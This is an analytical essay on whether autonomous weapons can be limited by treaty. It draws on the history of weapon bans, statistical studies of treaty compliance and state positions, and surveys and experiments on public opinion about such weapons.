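Weapons sometimes shape the rules that govern them. *Most Humane of All Weapons* argues that American air forces committed themselves to precision bombing and then used the norm of sparing civilians to justify it, rather than taking it up because that norm had grown stronger. This justification shifted attention from how many civilians died to how carefully the crew had aimed. Governments that promote autonomous weapons as precise may be shaping the rules for them in the same way.

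### Weapons that nobody tried to limit

Lists of past agreements are a biased sample because they leave out weapons that states never tried to limit. The machine gun killed far more soldiers than gas did in the First World War, but neither Hague conference tried to ban it, so it does not appear among the failures. If a century produced 100 new weapons, and states tried to limit 20 of them and succeeded with 10, half the attempts would have worked, but only a tenth of the weapons would be limited.

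The success rate among past attempts may be relevant to autonomous weapons, because an attempt to limit them is already under way, but it is probably too high. Most lists count attempts that reached a signed text, which the CCW talks have not. Proposals that failed early, such as Russia's submarine ban, are easy to overlook, and counting all of them would lower the rate.

The record also leaves out some successes. Governments sometimes hold back without any agreement, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the neutron bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to kill people while leaving buildings largely intact. Historians notice such restraint only when somebody had planned to build the weapon, and nobody knows how many weapons officials privately rejected because they seemed indecent.

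Scholars also choose which attempted limits to study. States have kept their promise not to put weapons on the Moon, but few ever wanted to, so their compliance reveals little about limits on weapons they do want. Limits on gas, bombing and submarines get more attention because they were tested in the world wars. The protocol on blinding lasers has not been tested in a comparable war, and nobody can say whether it would hold.

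### Which autonomous weapons resemble which case

Autonomous weapons that select people as targets most resemble anti-personnel mines, which also attack whoever sets off a sensor. The mine ban shows that states can define a large class of weapons triggered by people and give it up. There is little evidence that armies have widely fielded autonomous weapons of this kind, and in that respect they are closer to blinding lasers, which states banned before they were in wide use.

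Autonomous weapons that target people are harder to control than mines or blinding lasers. An inspector can recognise a mine, but a drone that hunts infantry may be identical to one that hunts tanks. In 2022 Scharre and Lamberth suggested avoiding this problem by banning all small armed drones, however intelligent, since anyone can see a drone. Ukraine now buys them by the million, so such a ban is probably no longer possible. The remaining option is a narrow rule, modelled on the laser protocol, against weapons specifically designed to select people as targets. It could restrain manufacturers, exporters and armies that do not expect an invasion, but the withdrawals from the mine treaty suggest that states bordering a dangerous neighbour would be the first to leave.

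The record is much less encouraging for a ban on autonomous weapons that attack vehicles, radars and ships. Armies already have many of these weapons, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) lists anti-radiation missiles and anti-armour weapons among them. States exempted anti-vehicle versions when they banned mines and cluster munitions, and they would very likely do so again. The remaining option is to restrict where and how armies may use the weapons, but rules of that kind failed for bombers, submarines and mines.

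Those rules failed largely because they required crews to accept danger or to achieve an accuracy they did not have. Limits on a drone's search area and flight time need not require either, because the drone can apply them itself. Armies already have mines that deactivate after a set period. An army could remove a drone's limits with a software update, but it would have less reason to do so than a submarine captain had to stay submerged, because a drone that attacks outside its intended area may hit the army's own side.

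Of the six histories, biological weapons are the nearest match, though not a close one, for AI in nuclear command, meaning software that could decide to launch nuclear weapons. In both cases governments have their own reasons to hold back, outsiders cannot see whether they do, and a secret programme could continue for years. Leaders do not want to hand the launch decision to a machine. When the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for retaliating if an attack killed its leaders, it left the final step to officers in a bunker.

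A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, such as the one Biden and Xi made in 2024, is therefore likely to hold, mainly because it requires little of the states that make it. It also helps that only nine governments need to take part and that the rule is simple to state. But a country that feared losing its leaders and communications in a first strike might automate more of its response and have no reason to tell anyone.

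## What statistical studies and survey experiments find

Scholars who study earlier weapon limits one at a time have to choose their cases, and their choice can affect their conclusions. Statistical studies reduce this problem by comparing many states or many wars. In survey experiments, researchers randomly divide people into groups, give each group different information, and compare their answers. Political scientists have used statistics to study which states want to ban autonomous weapons and whether treaties change what states do, and experiments to study when the public would accept the weapons.

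### Which states want a ban

Rosendorf (2021), in *Predictors of support for a ban on killer robots*, compared national positions when about 30 states wanted to ban autonomous weapons preemptively. He treats a ban as a response to an innovation that is still emerging. A government that lacks the money, technology or incentive to build the weapon gives up very little by supporting a ban and may prevent others from getting it, while a government that expects to build the weapon would have to give it up.

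His results fit this account. States with more financial and technological capacity were less likely to support a ban. Democracies and autocracies were both less likely to support one than states with mixed regimes. A strong humanitarian orientation or deep involvement in certain arms control agreements made support more likely. However, the study predicts only support for a ban, and a state that has not endorsed one may be undecided rather than opposed.

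The positions states took in 2026 offer a rough test of the finding on capacity.

| States | What their wealth and technology suggest | What they did in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Russia, Israel | Support unlikely | Voted against the UN resolution calling for negotiations |
| China, South Korea, France, Germany | Support unlikely | Did not vote against it |
| Austria, Belgium, Ireland, New Zealand | Support unlikely | Proposed negotiating a protocol |
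| Brazil, Mexico, Panama | Support more likely | Proposed negotiating a protocol |
| Belarus, North Korea | Support more likely | Voted against the resolution |

Capacity alone correctly predicts the votes of the three most important objectors, but not those of several other rich states. Humanitarian orientation probably explains the votes of Austria, Ireland and New Zealand. Belarus and North Korea are autocracies, which fits another of Rosendorf's findings, but they are also allies of Russia, which may be enough to explain their votes. The resolution committed no state to a ban, so not voting against it is weak evidence that a rich state would accept one.

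In a passage collected by Altmetric, a service that tracks online mentions of research, Rosendorf concluded that it would be exceedingly difficult to bring in Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States if campaigners kept insisting on prohibition. Three of the four voted no in 2026.

The study compares states at a single time, so it can suggest which governments will be reluctant but not when one will change its position. The United States voted yes in 2024 and no in 2025, though its wealth and technology were much the same in both years. Researchers also had little evidence of many governments' views. Human Rights Watch counted 97 countries, about half the world's states, that had explained their views in a multilateral forum between 2013 and 2020.

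Support for the UN resolutions held steady between 2023 and 2026, even as cheap drones spread. This also casts some doubt on the theory that states favour a ban because they cannot build the weapon, since support should then fall as the weapon becomes affordable. Governments may be slow to abandon a position they have announced, or they may want a ban for reasons that have little to do with capacity.

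If Rosendorf is even partly right, though, the first states to join a treaty will tend to be those least able to break it. Compliance could then be very high even if the treaty changed little.

### How a treaty can look better than it is

In an invented example, 100 states could join a treaty against autonomous weapons. Sixty join, and 57 of those comply. But 54 of the 60 would have complied without the treaty, because they had no plans for the weapons. Of the 40 states that stay out, 12 do not build them either.

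| | Joined | Stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 60 | 40 |
| Comply with the rule | 57 (95%) | 12 (30%) |
| Would comply if there were no treaty | 54 (90%) | 12 (30%) |

Comparing members with non-members shows a gap of 65 percentage points. The treaty's effect on its members accounts for only 5 points, the difference between 57 and 54. The other 60 points reflect the kind of state that joins, a distortion called the selection effect.

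Stopping three states from building the weapons can still be worthwhile. Six members would have built them without the treaty and three do with it, so the treaty halves the number of members that build them. It achieves much more if those it stops include a serious military power, such as South Korea or France, than if all three are small states with no arms industry.

In real life nobody can observe the bottom row of the table, so researchers have to estimate it, usually by finding non-members that resemble members in characteristics such as wealth, alliances and type of government. The method fails if states join for reasons that outsiders can't see. For example, a state might sign a ban because secret tests showed that the weapon was useless, and the treaty would then appear to have restrained that state.

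George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that compliance with treaties is often high because the treaties require little that states would not have done anyway. A study's result can also depend on its method. In 2005 Jana von Stein found that the states accepting an International Monetary Fund rule on open currency payments had mostly differed beforehand from those that did not. Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins reanalysed the question with a different method of matching states and concluded that accepting the rule did constrain them.

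### Compliance in wartime

Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, tested whether states that had ratified a treaty on the laws of war obeyed its rules better in wartime. He used ratings he had made with Hyeran Jo of how far each side in the interstate wars of the 20th century obeyed the rules on nine subjects, including chemical and biological weapons, aerial bombing, conduct at sea, and the treatment of prisoners and civilians.

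Democracies that had ratified complied more than democracies that had not, but ratification made no difference among other states. When both sides in a war had ratified, each side's conduct also followed the other's more closely, which Morrow calls reciprocity. Reciprocity can protect a rule, because a government that breaks it can expect the same in return, but it can also spread violations once they begin.

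Selection is part of his theory, so it is less of a problem here than it would be elsewhere. He treats ratification by a democracy as a signal that it intends to comply. The signal may only reveal what the government already meant to do, but it can still change what a rival does. In the trust game described earlier, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival's restraint is above two-thirds. If the rival's ratification raised the state's estimate from 60 to 70 percent, the treaty would change the state's decision without changing the rival's intentions. However, his results give little reason to read ratification by Russia or China as such a signal.

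Morrow's later book, *Order within anarchy*, also finds that states comply less with rules that individual soldiers can break on their own, and that violations tend to come early in a war. Generals can keep gas in a depot, but they cannot watch every soldier who takes a prisoner. A rule about which software an army installs on its drones seems closer to the rule on gas, while one that leaves each operator to choose between a manual and an autonomous setting seems closer to the rule on prisoners. His findings suggest that states would comply less with the second kind of rule.

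The two sides' conduct may move together because a desperate war makes both ruthless, even if neither is responding to the other. The political scientists Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco reported in 2006 that ratifying the treaties that protect civilians had no apparent effect on how many civilians states deliberately killed. That result is consistent with Morrow's, since he found that compliance was among the worst on the treatment of civilians, but it is a reason not to apply his average to every rule.

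Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, argues that international law works only as far as the parties can enforce it themselves. Autonomous weapons make this harder because an army often cannot tell an autonomous strike from a piloted one. It would not know when to retaliate, and it might retaliate against an enemy that had kept the rule.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the missing mine studies

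Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) is the best-known attempt to correct for the selection effect when measuring what a weapons treaty does. They used each state's record of joining other treaties to estimate its willingness to accept such commitments, and from that its likelihood of joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They then compared members with non-members that had been about as likely to join. After this adjustment, members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

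CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* summarises their two explanations. The first is that the treaty gives states information about each other's behaviour, which makes cheating riskier. The second is that it affects domestic politics in ways that favour compliance. The first explanation depends on inspections, and states have not designed an equivalent for military autonomy that armies would accept. The estimate is therefore stronger evidence for treaties in general than for a treaty on military autonomy.

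The result is also less certain than the method suggests. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* examines whether statistics can isolate the treaty's effect at all, and cites Fuhrmann and Lupu's table of 13 quantitative studies, whose results vary. Nearly every state has joined the treaty, and the few that never did include India, Israel and Pakistan, which all built the bomb, so there are hardly any ordinary non-members to compare with. Few countries have ever tried to build nuclear weapons, so reclassifying one or two of them can shift an estimate. A state may also give up its programme before joining, and a record of signing other treaties would not reveal that order.

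The treaty may also affect non-members. If Egypt's membership makes its neighbours feel safer, some of the treaty's benefit will appear in how they behave, even if they have not joined. Comparing members with non-members would then underestimate the treaty's effect. The comparison can therefore be biased in either direction, which critics overlook when they mention only the selection effect.

There appears to be no comparable statistical study of the mine or cluster munition treaties. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) compares the strategies of humanitarian disarmament campaigns but does not estimate the treaties' effects. Researchers could compare the five European states that left the mine treaty in 2025 and 2026 with similar states that stayed. If those that left now buy mines and those that stayed do not, the treaty was probably preventing purchases. The comparison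 would still be confounded, because the states that left are those most afraid of Russia.

### Opinion polls

Campaigners have a legal reason to commission polls. The Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war, refers to the "dictates of public conscience", and some advocates argue that a weapon most people find abhorrent violates it. The polling company Ipsos has asked people in more than 25 countries about autonomous weapons several times. The table compares two of its polls. Ipsos conducted the later one for the campaign against such weapons.

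| | Opposed, 2018 | Opposed, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all countries | 61% | 61% |
| Russia | 59% | 58% |
| Great Britain | 54% | 56% |
| United States | 52% | 55% |
| China | 60% | 53% |
| Israel | 41% | 53% |

The first column comes from Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use*. In the second, the average comes from Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), and the figures for the five countries come from Stop Killer Robots. On average, only 21 or 22 percent of respondents supported the weapons, and the rest of those not opposed had no opinion. India was the main exception in 2018, with 50 percent in favour and 37 percent against.

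These figures are evidence against the idea that governments follow public opinion on this subject. In the 2018 poll, 74 percent of South Koreans opposed the weapons, but their government still resisted a ban. Russia's government opposed a treaty even though a majority of Russians opposed the weapons.

Online polls also underrepresent some groups. Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, commissioned a later survey. Ipsos' *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024) warns that the survey's samples in China, India, Israel, Türkiye and five other countries were more urban, educated or affluent than the population. The earlier polls probably had similar gaps.

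The most detailed recent survey found milder opposition. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 how appropriate they thought six military uses of AI were, from reading satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. The last use was rated the least appropriate in every country, but its average score on a scale from 1 to 7 fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89.

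This does not prove that opinion has softened since 2021. The survey item described a "defense system" that destroys "enemy units on the battlefield", which sounds much more like missile defence than a drone hunting people. Respondents also judged it alongside five less controversial uses. Jungherr and colleagues expect an offensive weapon would have met stronger moral opposition.

In their survey, the best predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by a readiness to use military force. People who agreed that machines should never decide on life and death were no less supportive of the six uses taken together, but they were clearly less supportive of the fully autonomous one. Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive. Some may have reasoned that their country can't safely go without a dangerous technology, which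 would be the security dilemma at the level of the individual voter. Jungherr and colleagues note that a single survey cannot distinguish this from other explanations, such as a general sense that AI is important.

### What changes people's minds

The American research began with the political scientist Charli Carpenter, who surveyed 1,000 Americans in 2013. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* reports that 55 percent opposed autonomous weapons, including nearly 40 percent of the sample who strongly opposed them, and that 53 percent supported the new campaign to ban them.

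Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, objected that such surveys asked about the weapons without context. In his two experiments, Americans were more supportive of developing autonomous weapons if they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and more supportive of using them if this would protect American troops.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of opinion research, gives figures from a 2015 experiment that appears to be one of his. Support was 61 percent when respondents were told that the weapons protected American soldiers and worked better than the alternatives, and 41 percent when they were told that the weapons were for offensive use and worked no better. The descriptions differ in both purpose and effectiveness, so these two figures alone do not show which mattered more.

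Carpenter criticised the use of these results against the legal argument in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). The disagreement is largely about what a conscience is. Her survey measures it if conscience is what people say when asked about a weapon on its own, but Horowitz's experiment is the better test if conscience has to stay the same when people learn that an enemy has the weapon. The second standard seems more relevant to a treaty that has to last through a war. The two sets of results do not conflict, and Horowitz called her survey the departure point for his own article in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016).

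His finding about rivals means a government can raise support for its own programme by telling voters that an adversary already has one, a claim voters have no way to check.

Later experiments examined civilian casualties. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) gave 999 Americans a story about a UN-mandated operation against the insurgent group Boko Haram in Nigeria. A commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village and can send either a remotely piloted drone or one that chooses its own target. Different groups received different information about how often each drone mistakes civilians for insurgents.

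| What participants read about the risk to civilians | Preferred the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing specific | 7% |
| Both drones carry the same risk | About 13% |
| The piloted drone is somewhat riskier | About 61% |
| The piloted drone is much riskier | About 66% |

The last three figures are estimates made by applying the study's odds ratios to the 7 percent. The increase from the second row to the third is very large. Going from a small advantage to a large one added little, and the difference was not statistically significant.

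One reason for the low starting point is that people assume machines make more mistakes. A separate group of 300 Americans put the risk of hitting the wrong target at about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one. That assumption cannot be the whole explanation, because roughly 87 percent still chose the human pilot when the two risks were equal, and about a third did so when the pilot was much more likely to kill civilians. Some of them may not have believed the stated risks, and others seem to object to the machine regardless of its record.

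The experiment found little support for two other common arguments. Telling participants that officers would answer for unlawful deaths did not make them more willing to use the autonomous drone, although most people in a further survey of 1,037 Americans thought it harder to assign responsibility for an autonomous strike. A month later, the researchers asked the original participants about human dignity, including whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. Their answers provided limited evidence that people who cared more about dignity were more opposed to using the autonomous drone.

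In the 2020–21 Ipsos survey, 66 percent of opponents said that autonomous weapons would cross a moral line, while only 42 percent worried about malfunctions. People who give a pollster a moral reason may still change their choice when they hear that the machine kills fewer civilians. That is not necessarily inconsistent, since sparing civilians is a moral reason too. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) use two large American surveys to separate how strongly people feel that the issue is a moral one from whether they object to the weapon itself or to its results. Moral conviction was common, but some of the people who held it were concerned with results, especially the protection of civilians, and could change their minds if the results improved.

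Americans do not seem to be unusual in this. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues report an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries, though Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. This is evidence against the suspicion that earlier studies had inflated support by using terrorists as the target. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a 2024 Japanese study that found no significant preference for remotely controlled weapons over autonomous ones.

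These experiments suggest that campaigners' argument about errors works now but may stop working if the machines improve. They also suggest that the public would probably accept governments' promises of greater precision if there were evidence for them. But the experiments presented the error rates to participants as facts. Real figures would come from armies, and an army that wanted to use the weapons would have a reason to produce favourable ones.

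### Officers, officials and governments at war

Voters do not decide which weapons an army uses, so the views of officers and officials may matter more, but the evidence about them is thin. Carpenter (2013), in *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons*, reported that opposition was highest among active-duty troops. However, only about 0.6% of American adults were on active duty then, so a representative sample of 1,000 would include about six of them. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka cite surveys of AI researchers and American local officials that also suggest some aversion, but neither group commands military drones.

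Public opinion can still influence decision-makers. In a 2022 study, Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia showed British members of parliament polling data on a military deployment and found that it shifted their views. Erik Lin-Greenberg found in a 2021 study that public resistance made military officers more wary of recommending force. Both studies concerned whether to send forces somewhere, a question that voters notice. They would pay much less attention to a change in a drone's targeting software, which a government could make without telling anyone.

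The experiments also leave out jamming, the pressure that matters most in Ukraine. Participants in the Boko Haram scenario could always choose the piloted drone, and it always worked. Under heavy jamming, a commander's only alternatives to an autonomous drone may be sending soldiers or not striking. Horowitz's finding about protecting troops suggests that many people would then accept the autonomous drone, but he surveyed Americans at home about a hypothetical war.

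Jungherr and colleagues did not survey people in Ukraine, Russia, Israel, India, South Korea or Türkiye. They did include Finland and Taiwan, which both have a threatening neighbour, and differences between countries accounted for only about 5 percent of the overall variation in support. People who distrusted Russia were slightly more favourable to military AI in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain. But these countries were at peace, and fear of an enemy could influence people much more when their cities are under attack.
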